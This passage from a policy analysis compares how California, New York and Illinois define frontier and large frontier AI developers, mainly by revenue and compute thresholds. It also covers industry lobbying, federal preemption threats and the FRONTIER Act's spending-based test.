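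| Colorado HB25-1212 | Rutinel and Soper, February 11, 2025 | As introduced, at least $100 million on one model; as amended, at least $20 million on one model in five years and $100 million in total in any 12 months of those years | Lost in 2025 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Lightner, June 24, 2025 | At least $5 million on one model and $100 million in total over 12 months | House Judiciary Committee held a hearing; not enacted |
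| Illinois SB 3444 | Cunningham, February 4, 2026 | More than 10^26 operations or over $100 million on one model, to qualify for protection from liability | Back in the Senate Assignments Committee since May 2026 |
| Minnesota SF 4509 | Maye Quade, March 17, 2026 | None; covers anyone who has trained an AI model | Introduced; co-author joined in April 2026 |

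## Why did later state laws follow the revenue test?

A Massachusetts committee, New York's governor and the Illinois legislature all adopted California's revenue test within ten months of its enactment. The best explanation is that California had acted first and other states wanted a common definition. OpenAI also lobbied for matching laws, but the evidence for its influence is strongest in Illinois, the last of the three.

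### How Illinois got there

HB 3506, the Illinois bill that identified developers by training cost alone, stalled in spring 2025. By 2026, Illinois legislators were using California's terms. Didech, the sponsor of HB 3506, proposed outside audits of "large frontier developers" in a new bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. SB 3312, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act*, defined "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". SB 3312 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, as did SB 3444, the liability bill that still had a cost test.

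The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* replaced everything after the existing bill's enacting clause with a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to the law firm Akerman, the amended bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final version, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. It defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had "annual gross revenues in excess of $500,000,000" in the previous year. The table compares this text with New York's.

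| | New York's amended law | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Training that counts | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Same |
| Frontier developer | Depends on computing power the person "has used, or intends to use" | Someone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model |
| Revenue test | Over $500 million, with affiliates | Same |
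| Safety framework due | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes, from January 1, 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $1 million and $3 million | Same |

New York's and Illinois's definitions of a frontier developer could give different results for an unfinished training run. Suppose a start-up plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and has completed a quarter of it. In New York it is already a frontier developer because of the computing it intends to use. Illinois covers anyone who "initiates" the training of a frontier model, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold, and the start-up's model is still below it. The Illinois legislature presumably meant to include the start-up, since the word "initiates" would otherwise add very little to the definition.

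Illinois's main addition is an audit requirement that applies only to large frontier developers. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. If a developer first met the revenue test on January 1, 2030, the audit requirement would apply to it from about April 1.

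In 2025, a trade association objected to New York's proposed audits, arguing that there was no adequate AI auditing industry. Illinois gives auditors about eighteen months after the law's signing to prepare, which addresses that objection better than the 90 days in New York's early drafts.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* calls California's SB 53 a model for the Illinois act. The act's definitions fit that description, but its drafters also borrowed from New York. Illinois and New York both require large frontier developers to register, which California does not, and both set a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating a "large frontier model" without registering. Neither law defines that term, an omission that the two states' drafters are unlikely to have made independently.

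### California's example

Massachusetts offers the clearest evidence that other states were following California. The state's bill S.37 copied the cost test proposed in California's SB 1047. A committee replaced S.37 with S.2630 in October 2025, weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. CSIS reports that S.2630 has the same tests as SB 53, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

The timing weakens some other explanations, because the committee acted before Governor Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act and months before OpenAI lobbied for the Illinois bill. A CSIS analysis that ran through June 2026 still listed S.2630 among the bills in earlier stages of discussion, so the Massachusetts test was still only in a bill.

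### One set of rules for companies

Hochul's stated wish for a "unified benchmark" explains why other states kept California's test instead of writing a better one, which California's head start doesn't explain. The Illinois act has a provision with a similar purpose. It makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State", so Chicago cannot add its own rules.

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the result is. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states have created a de facto national compliance standard, because developers will offer their models in those states and nationwide. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the Illinois act as part of an "emerging patchwork".

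Both descriptions are partly right. A developer can determine once whether it is a large frontier developer, and the answer will be nearly the same in all three states, but its duties will differ in each. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that fear of a patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality". That argument is more convincing about which companies the laws cover than about what the laws require of them.

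### OpenAI and "reverse federalism"

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, uses the term "reverse federalism" for getting states to adopt similar laws. He argues that while there is no federal law, states can create a national standard by "passing laws that mirror one another". Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI lobbied in California and New York before turning to Illinois. In an opinion article in the Daily Herald, OpenAI said it had engaged with Illinois policymakers "as the bill took shape".

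This is good evidence that OpenAI wanted matching laws and had a chance to influence SB 315, but weak evidence that it chose the revenue test. In April 2026 it still backed SB 3444, which used training cost. Lehane's list of core elements for states to share covers safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, but no revenue or compute threshold. By then OpenAI would almost certainly have counted as large under either a revenue or a training-cost test, so it had little reason to prefer one.

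Lehane also warns that differing state laws would divert resources at start-ups and small companies. The three enacted laws give little support to that worry, because most start-ups have no duties under them.

Other companies also wanted narrow laws. While states were debating their bills, Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework that applied only to the largest AI systems and developers, according to CSIS. CSIS attributes the convergence of the state laws to a few companies, academics and advocacy groups that took part in nearly all the debates, and to coordination among key state legislators. This explains well why the laws share the vocabulary of frameworks and incidents, but it is a weaker explanation for the revenue test, because many of the same people worked on the European Union's rules, which have a lower compute threshold and let officials designate smaller models.

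### Threats from Washington

States wrote these laws while the federal government was trying to stop them. In summer 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision against state AI laws from a budget bill, and Congress left a similar one out of the defense bill that December, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). President Trump then signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and put some federal funding at risk for states with "onerous" ones.

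A state that expects a lawsuit has a reason to copy a law that large companies already follow. Colorado's experience made the threat of a lawsuit credible. Akerman reports that the state repealed a 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect, after political pressure and a lawsuit by xAI that the federal government joined. But that law concerned biased decisions, so we can learn little from its repeal about how to define a frontier developer.

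ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. Governor Pritzker gave federal inaction as a reason for state legislation. The Springfield Business Journal quotes him as saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling.

The main evidence that federal threats led states to adopt the revenue test is timing. CSIS found that the most burdensome state proposals failed while more moderate ones became law, as one would expect if federal pressure made legislators cautious. But opposition within the states may be enough to explain that pattern, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

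### A federal bill with a different test

A federal law could soon make the states' revenue test irrelevant. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026) covered a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the compute threshold but brings back a spending test. To qualify as a large frontier developer, a company and its affiliates must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in "AI-related development expenditures" over the preceding 36 months. These expenditures include training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, so they cover much more than the compute cost in New York's signed text. Experiments and abandoned runs would presumably count. Companies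 with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending fall into a higher tier with more duties.

The table applies the state and federal tests to three hypothetical companies, each with one foundation model above 10^26 operations.

| Company | New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million in revenue a year; $2 billion in AI spending over three years | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
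| No revenue; $5 billion in AI spending over three years | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| $50 billion in revenue a year; $600 million in AI spending over three years | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer |

The first company, the well-funded young laboratory that New York's revenue test moved into the lighter category, would count as large under the federal bill. A laboratory with no sales would still have only the lighter duties, however much it spent, because the bill requires a large developer to meet both of its financial conditions. The third company, which has very large sales but a modest AI program, would have fewer duties under the federal bill than under the state laws.

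The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of what the clause targets, which suggests that the word "new" does not exempt existing laws. State attorneys general could opt in to enforcing the federal rules. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork".

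Illinois also planned for a federal law. Its act lets a developer comply by following a federal law that a state agency has designated, if that law's requirements for incident reporting and outside audits are equivalent or stricter. The different size tests could cause trouble here, because Illinois would require the third company to have an audit and the FRONTIER Act would not.

As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to House committees on July 23. That month, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a separate Senate draft, reported by Reuters, that would also override state AI laws. Congress had passed neither by early December 2026, so the state thresholds remained in place.

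### Who can change the figures?

More efficient training can leave a fixed compute threshold too high, as critics of the RAISE Act had argued. CSIS notes that the threshold can also be too low if models slightly above 10^26 operations prove harmless. LawAI, a legal research group, raised both possibilities in comments on California's draft report on frontier AI, and warned that "without key champions", legislators would probably leave out ways to update their rules.

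The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) made a related criticism of California's law, arguing that small entities can develop "hugely influential and potentially risky models" as capable as those of large developers. The argument was awkward for CCIA, which had opposed the RAISE Act partly because of its burdens, since the obvious remedy is to impose duties on more companies. The criticism is still fair, because the revenue test sorts companies by their sales.

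Legislators knew that a revenue test could leave out risky models. Another 2026 bill in the Illinois General Assembly included a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation might then be necessary. In effect, the drafters chose to regulate the largest developers first and wait to see whether the law should cover others.

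AEI is more favorable to the state laws. Its report supports starting with mandated transparency, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good argument for asking companies to write their own safety frameworks, but a weaker one for a fixed numerical threshold, which is itself a prescriptive rule that the technology can outgrow.

CSIS says that the frameworks it compared generally allow for updates to the compute threshold. In New York and Illinois, state agencies can only recommend updates. New York's oversight office can send recommendations to the legislature from 2028, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security can include them in yearly reports from January 1, 2029. The Illinois act does not let the agency change the compute threshold or the $500 million revenue figure itself, and the revenue figure is not adjusted for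 inflation.

An earlier draft of SB 53 had a slightly stronger procedure. If California's attorney general decided that smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general had to promptly send the legislature a proposal. CSIS compares this to the European AI Office's power to designate models below the EU's threshold, but the comparison overstates the attorney general's power, because covering those developers would still have required a new law.

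The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would review them at least every two years, taking into account inflation, training costs and advances in efficiency. If better methods made a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations as dangerous as one trained with 10^26 operations is today, the Under Secretary would have to consider that advance but could not lower the threshold in response.

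One argument for leaving such decisions to legislators is that they answer to voters. Another is that a company planning a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars needs to know which rules will apply. But the states' wish for uniformity makes revision harder. If one state, such as Illinois, lowered its compute threshold alone, a developer could no longer use the same answer in all three states, and that state would lose much of what it gained by copying California.
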